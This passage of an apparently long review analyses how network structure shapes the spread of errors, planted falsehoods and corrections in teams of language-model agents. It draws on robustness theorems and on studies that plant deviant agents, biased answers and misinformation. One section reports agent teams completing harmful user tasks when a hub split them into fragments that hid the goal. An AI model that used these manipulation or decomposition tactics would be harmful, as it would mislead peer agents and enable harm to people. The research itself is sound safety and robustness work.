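Zhang and Sundaram call a group of agents r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is r-robust if, of any two non-overlapping groups, at least one is r-reachable. They prove that the filtering rule needs at least (f + 1)-robustness, and that (2f + 1)-robustness is always enough. The ring is only 1-robust, because when it is split into the two halves above, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other half.

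High connectivity does not prevent this deadlock. Two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by the links A–D, B–E and C–F, form a network with connectivity 3, which satisfies Dolev's conditions for one liar. But each agent has only one neighbour in the other triangle, and will discard that neighbour's number if the two triangles start with different numbers.

| Six agents in a | Links | Connectivity | Can any method guarantee agreement despite one liar? | Robustness | Does the filtering rule guarantee it? |
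|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 | No | 1 | No |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | No | 1 | No |
| Pair of joined triangles | 9 | 3 | Yes | 1 | No |
| Wheel | 10 | 3 | Yes | 2 | Not settled by these conditions |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | Yes | 3 | Yes |

A network with the same nine links and connectivity 3 can be made 2-robust if A, B and C each read all of D, E and F, but not one another. It then at least meets the necessary condition that the joined triangles fail.

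Zhang and Sundaram also analyse a rule for passing on a message from a trusted source. Agents next to the source accept it directly, while the others accept it only after f + 1 neighbours have sent them the same message. On a ring with f = 1, this rule protects C from one lying neighbour but also prevents it from learning what A wrote. A's message reaches B and F and then stops, because C has received it only from B and also needs it from D, while D is waiting to receive it from both C and E.

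### Why language-model agents may do better or worse

These theorems concern what a network can guarantee under the worst placement of the liars and the worst starting answers. Conditions are usually better than that, so a ring of language-model agents will often reach the right answer despite a deviant agent. In an ordinary debate, the deviant agent also sends the same answer to all its neighbours, whereas Dolev's liars can tell each neighbour something different.

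The more important difference is that the agents in these proofs cannot check whether a message is true. They can only compare it with other messages, so they need many routes. An agent that can rework the gem problem can reject 225 after seeing one correct solution, or without seeing any.

In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, reasoning before answering helped on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It made models 7.2 points more likely to keep a right answer against wrong peers and 9.6 points more likely to accept a right answer after making a mistake. On subjects that depend on recall, reasoning did not significantly change either likelihood. An agent that cannot check a fact for itself is more like the agents in the theorems, and having few neighbours can harm it more.

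Language-model agents can also do worse than the theorems predict, because the proofs assume that honest agents always follow the rules. In a complete graph of six agents, Dolev's guarantee covers one deviant agent but not two, so it no longer applies if the deviant agent persuades an honest one to repeat its claim.

One peer's right answer can make a model more likely to adopt the wrong answer given by the others. Soffer and colleagues told models that they and their peers belonged to particular groups, such as "Group Blue" or "Group Green". When all seven peers came from the model's own group and gave the same wrong answer, models that answered without reasoning adopted it 16.7% of the time, averaged over three ways of grouping them. When one of the seven instead came from the other group and gave the right answer, these models adopted the wrong answer 21.4% of the time. An extra link to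 an honest agent from another group could therefore make such models more likely to accept a false claim.

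## What happened when experimenters planted a deviant agent in different networks?

The safest network varied across experiments with planted deviant agents. A chain did best in some and worst in others, partly because the experiments also differed in where the deviant agents were placed, how many there were, and whether the honest agents could check the answer themselves.

### Five networks, one deviant agent

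*NetSafe* provides the fullest results. Yu and colleagues arranged six copies of GPT-4o-mini in five networks. One agent had to defend a wrong answer in every round and explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken. The other five were honest, and their instructions didn't warn them about this agent. All six answered alone in the first round and then exchanged answers nine times.

The agents judged 153 general-knowledge statements true or false (Fact), answered 127 multiple-choice questions on common sense (CSQA) and solved 113 school mathematics problems (GSMath). The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy in the last round. The figures in brackets are for teams with no deviant agent.

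| Final accuracy (%) | Links | Fact | CSQA | GSMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 84.2 (93.7) | 65.4 (65.8) | 83.7 (87.6) |
| Binary tree | 5 | 75.0 (92.6) | 57.5 (62.9) | 83.0 (87.6) |
| Ring | 6 | 78.2 (91.8) | 61.4 (64.3) | 83.9 (88.8) |
| Wheel | 10 | 66.8 (92.9) | 53.5 (66.7) | 84.8 (89.4) |
| Complete graph | 15 | 80.4 (93.5) | 58.3 (63.8) | 85.8 (89.4) |

In the binary tree, the top agent links to two agents below it, which link to the remaining three. Yu and colleagues call the wheel network a star.

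### Do better-connected networks do worse?

With one deviant agent, Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that better-connected networks are more vulnerable. The complete graph has two and a half times as many links as the ring, but it scored about two points higher on both Fact and GSMath and three points lower on CSQA. The chain and the tree have the same number of links, yet their final scores on Fact were nine points apart.

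Yu and colleagues also ranked the networks by efficiency, their measure of how directly messages can cross a network, and compared this with the ranking by final accuracy. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was −0.2 on Fact, −0.4 on CSQA and 0.8 on GSMath. If connectivity were the main danger, all three correlations would be strongly negative.

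The GSMath ranking deserves little weight. Only 2.8 points separate the best network from the worst, and Yu and colleagues report variances of about 0.001 between runs. If they calculated these variances from accuracies expressed as proportions, a typical run was about three points from the average.

### Two exchanges or nine

The debates were long, at nine exchanges, and most of the differences between networks appeared late. After two exchanges on Fact, the chain scored 89.3%, the complete graph 88.4% and the wheel, the lowest, 84.4%. On GSMath at that point, the complete graph scored 89.6% with a deviant agent and 89.5% without one. The deviant agent did its damage on GSMath over the next seven exchanges, so a team that stopped after two would have avoided it.

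Yu and colleagues repeated the Fact test with six copies of Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that gave in much more easily, and the timing was very different.

| Honest accuracy on Fact (%), Claude 3 Haiku | Before any exchange | After two exchanges | After nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78.0 | 72.2 | 28.6 |
| Binary tree | 78.5 | 50.9 | 20.0 |
| Ring | 79.3 | 58.1 | 15.1 |
| Wheel | 76.2 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
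| Complete graph | 77.0 | 35.1 | 18.9 |

Removing links delayed the harm but did not prevent it. After two exchanges, the chain was 37 points ahead of the complete graph, but by the end every network was far below the 50% that guessing would give.

### Where the deviant agent sat

Yu and colleagues put the deviant agent at the end of the chain, at the top of the tree and at the hub of the wheel. One other agent read its messages in the chain and five did in the wheel, so the networks compared in the main results differ in the deviant's position as well as in density.

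The paper measures the deviant agent's position by its eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when an agent's neighbours are themselves well connected. The score is 0.232 in the chain, 0.408 in the ring and the complete graph, 0.512 in the tree and 0.544 at the hub of the wheel. On both Fact and CSQA, final accuracy is lower at each higher score. There is no such pattern on GSMath.

The next table shows the harm alongside the deviant agent's direct reach and its share of what its readers read. The harm is given as a loss relative to the same network with no deviant agent.

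| | Honest agents that read the deviant agent | Its share of what they read | Loss on Fact | Loss on CSQA | Loss on GSMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 1/2 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Ring | 2 | 1/2 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Binary tree | 2 | 1/2 and 1/3 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Wheel | 5 | 1/3 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| Complete graph | 5 | 1/5 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison. A wheel with a deviant agent at the hub is a complete graph without five of the links between honest agents, so the deviant agent reaches everyone directly in both. Removing those five links doubled the loss on Fact and more than doubled it on CSQA. The previous section derived this effect from a simple vote, where an agent that hears fewer honest answers is easier to mislead. The result also fits *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), which treats star and fully connected networks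 as opposite extremes.

However, the deviant agent may not need to be at the hub to do damage. In a further test on CSQA, Yu and colleagues moved it from the hub to the rim of the wheel, and final accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 55.5%. That is still 11 points below the wheel with no deviant agent, twice the loss on the complete graph. Moving the deviant agent from the top of the tree to the position of an agent just below changed accuracy by half a point.

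Accuracy rose to 67.5% when the deviant agent was moved from the end of the chain to the next position, although this should have done more harm, as it does in the simple vote. That is higher than the accuracy with no deviant agent, so differences of two points are probably noise. Some of these runs also seem to have used a different sample, because one of the percentages is 62.50, which is impossible with 127 questions, five agents and three runs.

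### A chain that did worst

The ranking changed completely in *Corrupting Ties*, a November 2026 experiment by Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues. They had teams of five agents predict from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. They replaced an agent's answer with one based only on the person's gender, added a sexist justification, and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed least in complete graphs and in networks where each agent read three others, and most in chains and one-way rings.

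With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's answer in the chain with a bad one changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and replacing the second agent's answer changed 32% of the third's. In the star, replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while replacing the answers of all four outer agents changed only about 13.5% of the hub's final decisions. Replacing one, two or three of the outer agents' answers hardly affected the hub's final decision.

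The two studies' chains worked differently. In *NetSafe*, links ran both ways, and every agent answered alone before reading any others. The only agent that read the deviant agent's answers also read an honest agent's. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, each agent after the first read one predecessor's answer before giving its only answer, and the last agent decided for the team. An agent that read the planted answer therefore read no other. In that study's denser networks, agents formed their own views first and settled the result by a vote. The denser networks' advantage may come from these differences as much as from their extra links.

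The planted answers were also temporary, and the affected agents then went back to answering normally, so the experiment measures how a team recovers from one bad message. A deviant agent that argues for nine rounds is a harder test. A changed decision also does not always mean that the planted claim was adopted. With Gemma-4-26B, decisions in the chain changed often but tended to move away from the planted bias.

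### Teams whose members have different jobs

A chain also did badly in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025). Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems and measured the team's performance on code generation, mathematics, translation and judging written answers.

| Structure | Systems and number of agents | Faulty agent | Who gives the final answer | Average drop |
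|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | The programmer | A tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | An assistant or programmer | A user or assistant | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | A debater or solver | A judge or critic | 5.5% |

The systems ranked in the same order with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of introducing faults. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, and neither figure matches the 5.5% reported elsewhere.

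This ranking is weak evidence about the effect of links. The systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents, and a flat team of two has only one link. Self-collaboration and SPP did only code generation, the task on which faults did the most harm, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. This difference may have made the linear and flat structures look worse.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. In the hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent compares several versions of the same work, so one bad version doesn't necessarily decide the outcome. In a linear system, the faulty programmer is the only one writing the program. Adding a second programmer might therefore help more than adding links between the existing agents.

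They also found that faulty agents did more damage when they were higher in the hierarchy. On code generation, Camel scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the assistant was faulty. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. The instructing agent and the product manager had authority over other agents' work, which a graph of who reads whom does not show.

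### One deviant agent or several

Yu and colleagues' claim about connectivity holds up much better when two of the six agents are deviant.

| Points lost with two deviant agents | Fact | CSQA | GSMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 12.3 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Ring | 20.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Binary tree | 29.2 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Wheel | 35.9 | 27.7 | 16.2 |
| Complete graph | 35.0 | 22.9 | 15.9 |

On Fact, the complete graph ended 2.2 points above the ring with one deviant agent but 13.2 points below it with two. With two deviants, each honest agent on the complete graph read two agents defending the same wrong answer and only three other honest agents. The experiments on conformity showed that models often give in more readily when several peers agree.

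The position of the second deviant agent probably helped the sparser networks. In the transcripts that Yu and colleagues print from teams with two deviant agents, agents 0 and 1 are the deviant ones. If the numbers run in order around the ring, those two were side by side. Only two honest agents then read a deviant one, the same number as with one deviant agent, and each still had an honest neighbour on its other side. In the chain, still only one honest agent would read a deviant one. If the two deviant agents had been two places apart on the ring, the agent between them would have read only the false answer.

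Something like this seems to have happened in the tree. If agent 1 was just below the top, the two agents below it had no other neighbour. With two deviant agents, the honest agents' accuracy on Fact fell by 13.1 points in the first exchange, compared with 3.8 when only the top agent was deviant. With two deviant agents, the tree also lost more accuracy on GSMath than the complete graph did, although it has a third as many links.

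On the complete graph, accuracy on GSMath fell from 89.4% with no deviant agents to 44.3% with five deviant agents and one honest one. Adding honest agents did not always raise accuracy. In the star graph with one deviant agent, accuracy on Fact fell from 74.9% to 71.1% when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

Several faulty agents do less harm if their errors disagree. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, gave every agent a probability p of producing a random answer in each round. They measured a team's resilience as

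R = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

where F(p) is the team's accuracy at error rate p. A team whose accuracy never fell would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5. The researchers conclude that resilience generally rises with the number of agents and the number of links.

Adding links raised resilience only slightly, however. For the two methods tested on random networks, average resilience across three benchmarks was 0.76 when agents read one other on average and 0.79 when they read three. Extra votes seem to have helped more than extra reading, since doubling a team from 10 to 20 agents while keeping 20 one-way links raised average resilience from 0.72 to 0.78, even though each agent then read half as many others.

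These networks were also all fairly sparse. The densest had a third of the possible links, so the results don't show how a complete graph would have done. The arrangement of links mattered too. In one comparison, a hierarchical network was more resilient than a centralised one with the same number of agents and links. For ten agents and ten links, Zhou and colleagues' trained generator produced a network in which every agent had the same number of links.

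Random failures are easier to handle than a deviant agent. Two agents that fail at random often give different wrong answers, and neither defends its answer in the next round. Adding links then mostly gives each agent more honest answers that agree with one another.

### Whether the honest agents can check

In *NetSafe*, the loss of accuracy depended more on the type of question than on the network. Averaged over the five networks, accuracy with one deviant agent fell by 18.2% on Fact, 7.4% on CSQA and 3.2% on GSMath. Yu and colleagues were surprised, having expected long calculations to offer more places for a false claim to take hold, but an agent can check a calculation by redoing it.

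The honest agents had weaker grounds for resisting the deviant agent when they debated the Fact statements. A language model had written these statements under an instruction to make each one absolutely correct, so the deviant agent was presumably always arguing that a true sentence was false. It could do this by quibbling. In one debate, the statement was that, according to the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. The deviant agent objected that this left out the fact that energy changes form. An honest agent that had begun with "true" accepted the objection by the fourth round and answered "false" until the end. It had changed its mind about what counts as a correct summary, not about the physics, and no calculation could settle that question.

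When the deviant agent defended a stereotype instead, the honest agents' accuracy stayed above 99% in all five networks, so a sparse network had almost no harm to contain. Better-connected teams changed the deviant agent's answer more often.

A check from outside the conversation can have the same effect. Self-collaboration, one of the linear systems in Huang and colleagues' study, runs its programs through a compiler. Syntax errors hardly affected this system. Errors that let a program run but made it do the wrong thing did more damage in most of the six systems, since a compiler cannot detect them. Obvious errors occasionally helped. In one Camel conversation, a planted mistake led the second agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent then fixed an older mistake as well.

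The subject of a task is a poor guide to how easily agents can check it. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduced 108 longer tasks, called MisinfoTask, and scored from 0 to 10 how far each team of agents' final output served a planted false claim. With DeepSeek-V3, tasks about verifying and comparing facts scored 2.6, while tasks about interpreting code scored 5.1, the reverse of what *NetSafe*'s results might suggest. The verification tasks told agents to look for errors. In the code tasks, a language model only simulated the tools, so agents had less of a check than they would in real programming.

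The planted claims cut the success rate from 87.5% to 67.7% in teams whose networks a planning agent had designed for each task. Li and colleagues also tested a chain and a complete graph, and they report significant harm in all three arrangements. In one version of the test, the false claim was in a database that every agent could search, so removing links between agents could not keep any of them from finding it.

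Agents also need to see enough of a task to judge it. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied a different threat, using teams of GPT-4o agents with specialised jobs. Every agent was honest, but the user asked the team to do something harmful. The table gives the share of harmful tasks the teams completed, so lower is better.

| Harmful tasks completed (%) | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop computer |
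|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Complete graph | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The complete graph was the safest network for web browsing, safer even than a single agent, but the star was the safest team in the other two settings. The desktop setting had only 44 tasks, so the gap between the star and the chain there is only three tasks (four against seven).

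Hagag and colleagues attribute much of this to what each agent could see. In the star, the hub broke a request into small steps, and the agent that clicked a button or filled in a form did not know what the step was for. On the complete graph, every agent saw the whole goal and could refuse. In the coding chain, a harmful request reached the programmer as an ordinary-looking design. The network mattered less when the model could recognise harm from a fragment of the request, as with GPT-5.4, which completed none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement.

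## How much correct information is lost when links are removed?

The loss depends mostly on whether agents hold different information. When every agent sees the whole question, reducing a complete graph to a chain seems to halve the influence of one agent's right answer and to reduce that of one agent's wrong answer slightly more. That estimate comes from a single experiment and rests on two assumptions. When each agent holds a fact that the others lack, a team can lose much more correct information if links are removed. But agents often fail to mention or use such facts, and removing a link loses no correct information if the link wasn't carrying anything useful.

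### One experiment that measured both effects

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how well false claims were contained and how often corrections were lost in the same kind of team. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For each network, the researchers collected 500 questions the team had answered correctly and 500 it had answered wrongly. They made one agent give a wrong answer to each question in the first set, and put the right answer into one agent's prompt for each question in the second. They then checked whether the team's final answer had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

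The researchers varied the networks between a complete graph and a chain by removing or adding links step by step. All links ran one way. The agents answered in a fixed order, and each could read answers only from earlier agents.

The flip indicator, which the paper calls the Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect (CAPE), applies to one agent and one question:

CAPEᵢ = 1 if changing agent i's answer changes whether the team is right, and 0 otherwise

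A score for the whole network then averages this indicator over its n agents, after dividing each value by the square root of the agent's degree dᵢ:

score = (1/n) × Σ CAPEᵢ / √dᵢ

Shen and colleagues divide by √dᵢ because they expect well-connected agents to have more influence anyway. A high score means that errors spread easily on the first set of questions and that correct answers spread easily on the other set.

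Both scores were highest on the complete graph and lowest on the chain. The chain's error score was up to 19% lower than the complete graph's, while the complete graph's score for right answers was 10.5% higher than the chain's. The team was most accurate on MMLU at moderate densities. Shen and colleagues conclude that a good network is moderately sparse, with many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones. They based a network-design method, EIB-Learner, on this idea.

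### What the weighting does to the comparison

Dividing by √dᵢ makes the two networks' scores hard to compare. On the complete graph, every agent has five links, so each flip counts for 1/√5 = 0.447. On the chain, the two end agents have one link each and the other four have two, so a flip counts for (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.707)/6 = 0.805 on average. If changing any agent's answer always flipped the team's answer in both networks, the chain would score 80% higher even though both networks would be equally sensitive.

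The chain scored lower anyway, so its flips must have been much rarer. We can estimate how much rarer if we assume that the reported percentages are relative changes in the score and that every agent in a network flips the team's answer equally often.

| Complete graph = 100 | Chain's score | Chain's flips, without the weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's error spoils a right answer | 81 | 81 × 0.447/0.805 = 45 |
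| One agent's right answer rescues a wrong one | 100/1.105 = 90.5 | 90.5 × 0.447/0.805 = 50 |

On these assumptions, the chain prevented 55% of the harmful flips and 50% of the helpful ones, so containment and correction loss are nearly equal once the weighting is removed. In the published figures, which are weighted, containment is almost twice as large as correction loss (19% against 10.5%).

The paper does not state whether its percentages are relative. "Reduced by up to 19%" normally means a relative change, but it could mean a drop of 0.19 on the score's own scale. In that case, changing one agent's answer would have to flip at least 42.5% of the complete graph's right answers, because the complete graph's highest possible score is 0.447. This seems a lot for one agent in six. In *NetSafe*, a deviant agent that argued for nine rounds on a complete graph lowered the honest agents' accuracy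 by about 13 points at most, although those agents ran on a different model. If the percentages are nevertheless absolute, containment was clearly the stronger effect. For example, if the flip rate on the complete graph were 60% for both errors and right answers, the chain's rates would be about 10% and 20% respectively.

The assumption of equal flips affects only the chain's figures, since all agents on the complete graph have the same weight. It is probably false for the chain, because a message from the first agent in a one-way chain has to pass through five others, while the last agent reports directly. The chain's true figures could therefore be from 36 to 51 for errors and from 40 to 57 for right answers. The ratio between them is more certain. If the same positions matter for errors as for right answers, the weights cancel, and the figure for errors is 0.81 × 1.105 = 0.90 times the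 figure for right answers.

The indicator also compares two separate runs, so if GPT-3.5 sometimes changes its answer when asked again, some flips would have happened without any interference, making the networks look more alike than they are. The planted right answers may also have been weaker than real corrections. An agent given the answer in its prompt has no reasoning of its own to show, and Zhao and colleagues found that agents respond to explanations as well as to answers.

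### From flips to accuracy

If a chain halves the effect of both errors and corrections, the benefit of removing links depends on which are more common. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one agent has an error that could spoil a right answer on 40, and one agent has an insight that could correct a wrong answer on 20. If messages on the complete graph change the result in 20% of these cases, the team loses 8 questions and gains 4. On a chain, with the rates estimated above, it loses 3.6 and gains 2, which is 2.4 questions better overall. If errors occur on 20 questions and insights on 40 instead, the complete graph has a net gain of 4 questions and the chain only 2.2.

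Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that harmful messages were slightly more common than helpful ones in their teams. On 1,000 MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 agents in a chain scored 1.5 points higher than those on a complete graph with five agents, and 2.4 points higher with seven or nine. With nine agents, the chain cost less than half as much to run.

In another comparison, using GPT-4o on six benchmarks, random networks averaged 85.3%, the chain 84.5% and the complete graph 82.2%. This is only weak support for the claim that moderate density is best. On MMLU, the random network and the complete graph differed by only three of 153 questions. About half of the chain's average lead over the complete graph came from GSM8K, where the complete graph scored 80.1%, less than a single agent. Standard debate scored 91.4% on GSM8K, although its agents also normally read all the others' messages.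 Something other than density, such as the fixed speaking order, must therefore explain much of the complete graph's poor result.

Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the low error scores of sparse networks. When the researchers gave one GPT-4o agent an adversarial prompt, accuracy in chains and trees fell by as much as 11.8%. In a one-way chain, information can't bypass a bad agent, so every later agent depends on what it passes on. The average error over all positions can be low even if a bad agent does a lot of damage in some of them.

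### Facts that only one agent holds

In these experiments, every agent could read the whole question, so an agent that missed a correction could still work out the answer. That is no longer possible when agents hold different parts of the evidence. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. It is based on the hidden profile, a test from social psychology. All the agents know some shared facts, which favour a wrong option. Each agent also has a fact of its own, and the right option becomes clear only when the agents combine these facts.

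In one task, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate over a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel.

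Suppose the leaders form a ring in that order and each states its fact. After one exchange, each has three of the four facts. The leaders who started with the river and the dam can rule out the bridge, but each lacks half of the evidence about the tunnel. The other two can rule out the tunnel but not the bridge. A second exchange gives everyone all four facts if they also repeat what they have just learned. On a complete graph, one exchange is enough. Removing two of the six links therefore leaves no leader certain of the answer after one exchange, but the team may lose nothing if it continues.

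Every agent in Li and colleagues' HiddenBench study could read all the earlier messages, so the study does not test the effect of removing links. Its results show how much information can fail to spread even when every link is open. Across 15 models, teams whose facts were divided among the agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% in teams, 31 points below its score with full information. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

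In further tests on 18 tasks, teams of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time, but 92.6% of the time when each agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, accuracy rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but in ordinary discussion they tended to agree on what everyone already knew before anyone raised the important facts. Asking agents to share all their information helped much less than requiring it. In a test of GPT-4.1 on three tasks, asking raised accuracy to 46.7%.

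Removing links from such a team might therefore do little harm, since the links carried few of the facts that mattered. A team whose agents disclose what they know could lose much more. For GPT-4.1, full disclosure added 89 points, and a network that kept the disclosed facts from spreading could lose most of that gain.

Larger teams did worse. GPT-4.1 teams of three were right 51.4% of the time and teams of seven 2.3%, although the tasks differed by team size. Part of the decline is expected if every fact is necessary. If each agent mentioned its fact 80% of the time, all the facts would come out in 51% of teams of three and 21% of teams of seven, which is a smaller decline than the one measured.

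### How much a message is worth

The content of agents' messages can matter as much as who receives them. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents working out whether a shop delivered the type of connector a customer ordered. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the shop delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. They can settle the question by sharing the types they know, but not by sharing only their estimates.

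They measure the loss from sending estimates instead of evidence as

R(P) − R(U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

Here Y is the outcome, S is what all agents know, U is their private evidence and P is their estimates. R is the lowest average log loss achievable with the given information, where log loss is −log of the probability assigned to what actually happened. The term on the right is the conditional mutual information, which is how much someone who already had S and P would still learn about Y from the private evidence. In the connector example, R(P) is one bit and R(U) is zero, so the estimates lose all the information that the private evidence held about the outcome.

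The same quantity gives a ceiling on the value of a link to a perfect reasoner. If an agent already has information Z and a link would deliver message M, the most it can gain is

R(Z) − R(Z, M) = I(Y; M | Z)

A message naming the delivered type gives one bit of useful information to an agent that already knows the ordered type, but none to an agent that doesn't. The loss from removing several links is therefore not the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. If a third agent learns each type through a separate link, removing either link loses as much useful information as removing both.

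A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from another agent's solution to a mathematics problem they share, because the question already determines the answer. Real agents make mistakes, so another agent's solution can still help them.

Chu and Shen changed the form and order of messages while keeping the same agents in contact. When two agents had to check an order against a product's specifications, they got 44 of 60 cases right by combining their probability estimates and all 60 by passing on the specifications. In another task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual. With 64 tokens for messages, Qwen3.5-27B teams answered all 100 cases when the first agent sent its code before the other replied, but only 74 when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. Sending the code first had no advantage for small manuals when a compact encoding fit the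 whole manual into one message.

Removing one direction of a link can eliminate this benefit even if the facts can still reach the agents that need them. An agent can ask for what it needs only if the agent that has it can read the question. In the one-way networks that Shen and colleagues tested, no agent could question the agents whose messages it read.

### Reading one source or many

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did change who read whom while agents held different facts. The study ran HiddenBench tasks on eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one of them acting as a hub. A program ranked each agent's peers by influence and added their messages to its prompt in that order until the included peers accounted for 90% of the total influence. At the narrowest setting, the hub alone reached 90%, so the other agents read only the hub, while at the widest they read nearly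 everyone. The hub was honest in some runs and deviant in others, where it read nobody and kept defending the same wrong option.

The researchers also tested six agents on a version of the party game Werewolf, in which each innocent player has a truthful clue and the clues together identify the culprit. The culprit was the hub, and it made a false accusation in some games but not in others.

| Team accuracy (%) | Agents read only the hub | Agents read nearly everyone | Difference |
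|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, honest hub | 58.3 | 71.7 | 13.4 |
| HiddenBench, deviant hub | 8.3 | 73.3 | 65.0 |
| Werewolf, no false accusation | 71 | 91 | 20 |
| Werewolf, false accusation | 0 | 87 | 87 |

The rows without a deviant message are the closest available measure of correction loss when facts are divided among agents. The HiddenBench difference is only eight tasks out of 60, but Werewolf also shows a loss, with 100 games per setting. Both losses are larger than nearly all the differences between sparse and complete networks on ordinary benchmarks.

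With a deviant hub, removing links had no protective effect, because it removed the messages that would have contradicted the hub and kept the hub's own. The deviant hub made no measurable difference on HiddenBench when agents read nearly every other agent's messages. *NetSafe* found a less extreme form of this effect when it compared the wheel with the complete graph. Removing links between honest agents doubled the harm done by a deviant hub.

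Liu and colleagues describe a case in which only the messages changed. A team had to find shelter after a chemical spill, and the shared facts favoured a lodge. An agent with no private fact read only the hub's message, which warned about a different site, and chose the lodge. When the same agent also read that the road to the lodge had washed out and that a ranger station had a working radio, it correctly chose the station. Only one of the three messages it read ended with the right answer, so the agent was responding to the facts rather than choosing the most common answer.

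The prompts probably contributed to the good results with wide reading. Every agent was told to first state any facts that others might not have, and later to combine everyone's facts. This addresses the failure that Li and colleagues found in HiddenBench, and it may be why eight copies of a small model did better than the average team in that study.

The loss came from everyone depending on one source, which a sparse network need not involve. Liu and colleagues also calculated an effective sample size for teams of 12 that repeatedly average their estimates:

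effective sample size = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

where qᵢ is the weight of agent i's original information in the team's final estimate. If all 12 agents count equally, the result is 12. If one agent decides everything, it is 1. At the narrow setting, a network with hubs had an effective sample size of 3.0, which rose to 9.8 at the wide setting. In a network where every agent had the same number of neighbours, it was 12 at both settings. A ring can therefore preserve everyone's information in principle, given enough rounds and agents that relay faithfully. But this calculation is about averaging numbers, and a fact such as a flooded bridge is lost if one agent along the way leaves it out.

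Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, also changed the network and kept the model fixed. In large teams, success on coordination tasks ranged from above 90% to below 30%, depending on the network. Coordination requires agents to make compatible choices, so this result is better evidence about the need for contact than about the loss of a correct fact.

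### Corrections that arrive and have no effect

A correction that reaches an agent may still change nothing, in which case removing the link that carried it would make no difference. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. They removed no links, and agents could choose whom to contact. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9% of the time. On the hardest tasks, such as sorting a list spread across the whole team, success fell to zero with 50 or more agents. As teams grew, agents also contacted a smaller share of their teammates, even though the tasks required more contact.

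*Silo-Bench* attributes agents' failures to not combining information they had already gathered, whereas HiddenBench attributes them to not sharing it. The tasks may explain the difference, since ruling out a bridge takes two sentences of evidence, while sorting a long list takes an exact calculation on everything received. The evidence for the *Silo-Bench* explanation is also indirect, because it relies on partial credit for close or partly correct answers, which an agent can get without having received all the data.

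Ignored corrections also seem to be common in debates where every agent has the whole question. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and found a failure to recover or correct in 94.9% of them. A debate that ends wrong has almost by definition failed to recover, so their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Agents kept to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, while reasoning errors occurred in 35% of each group.

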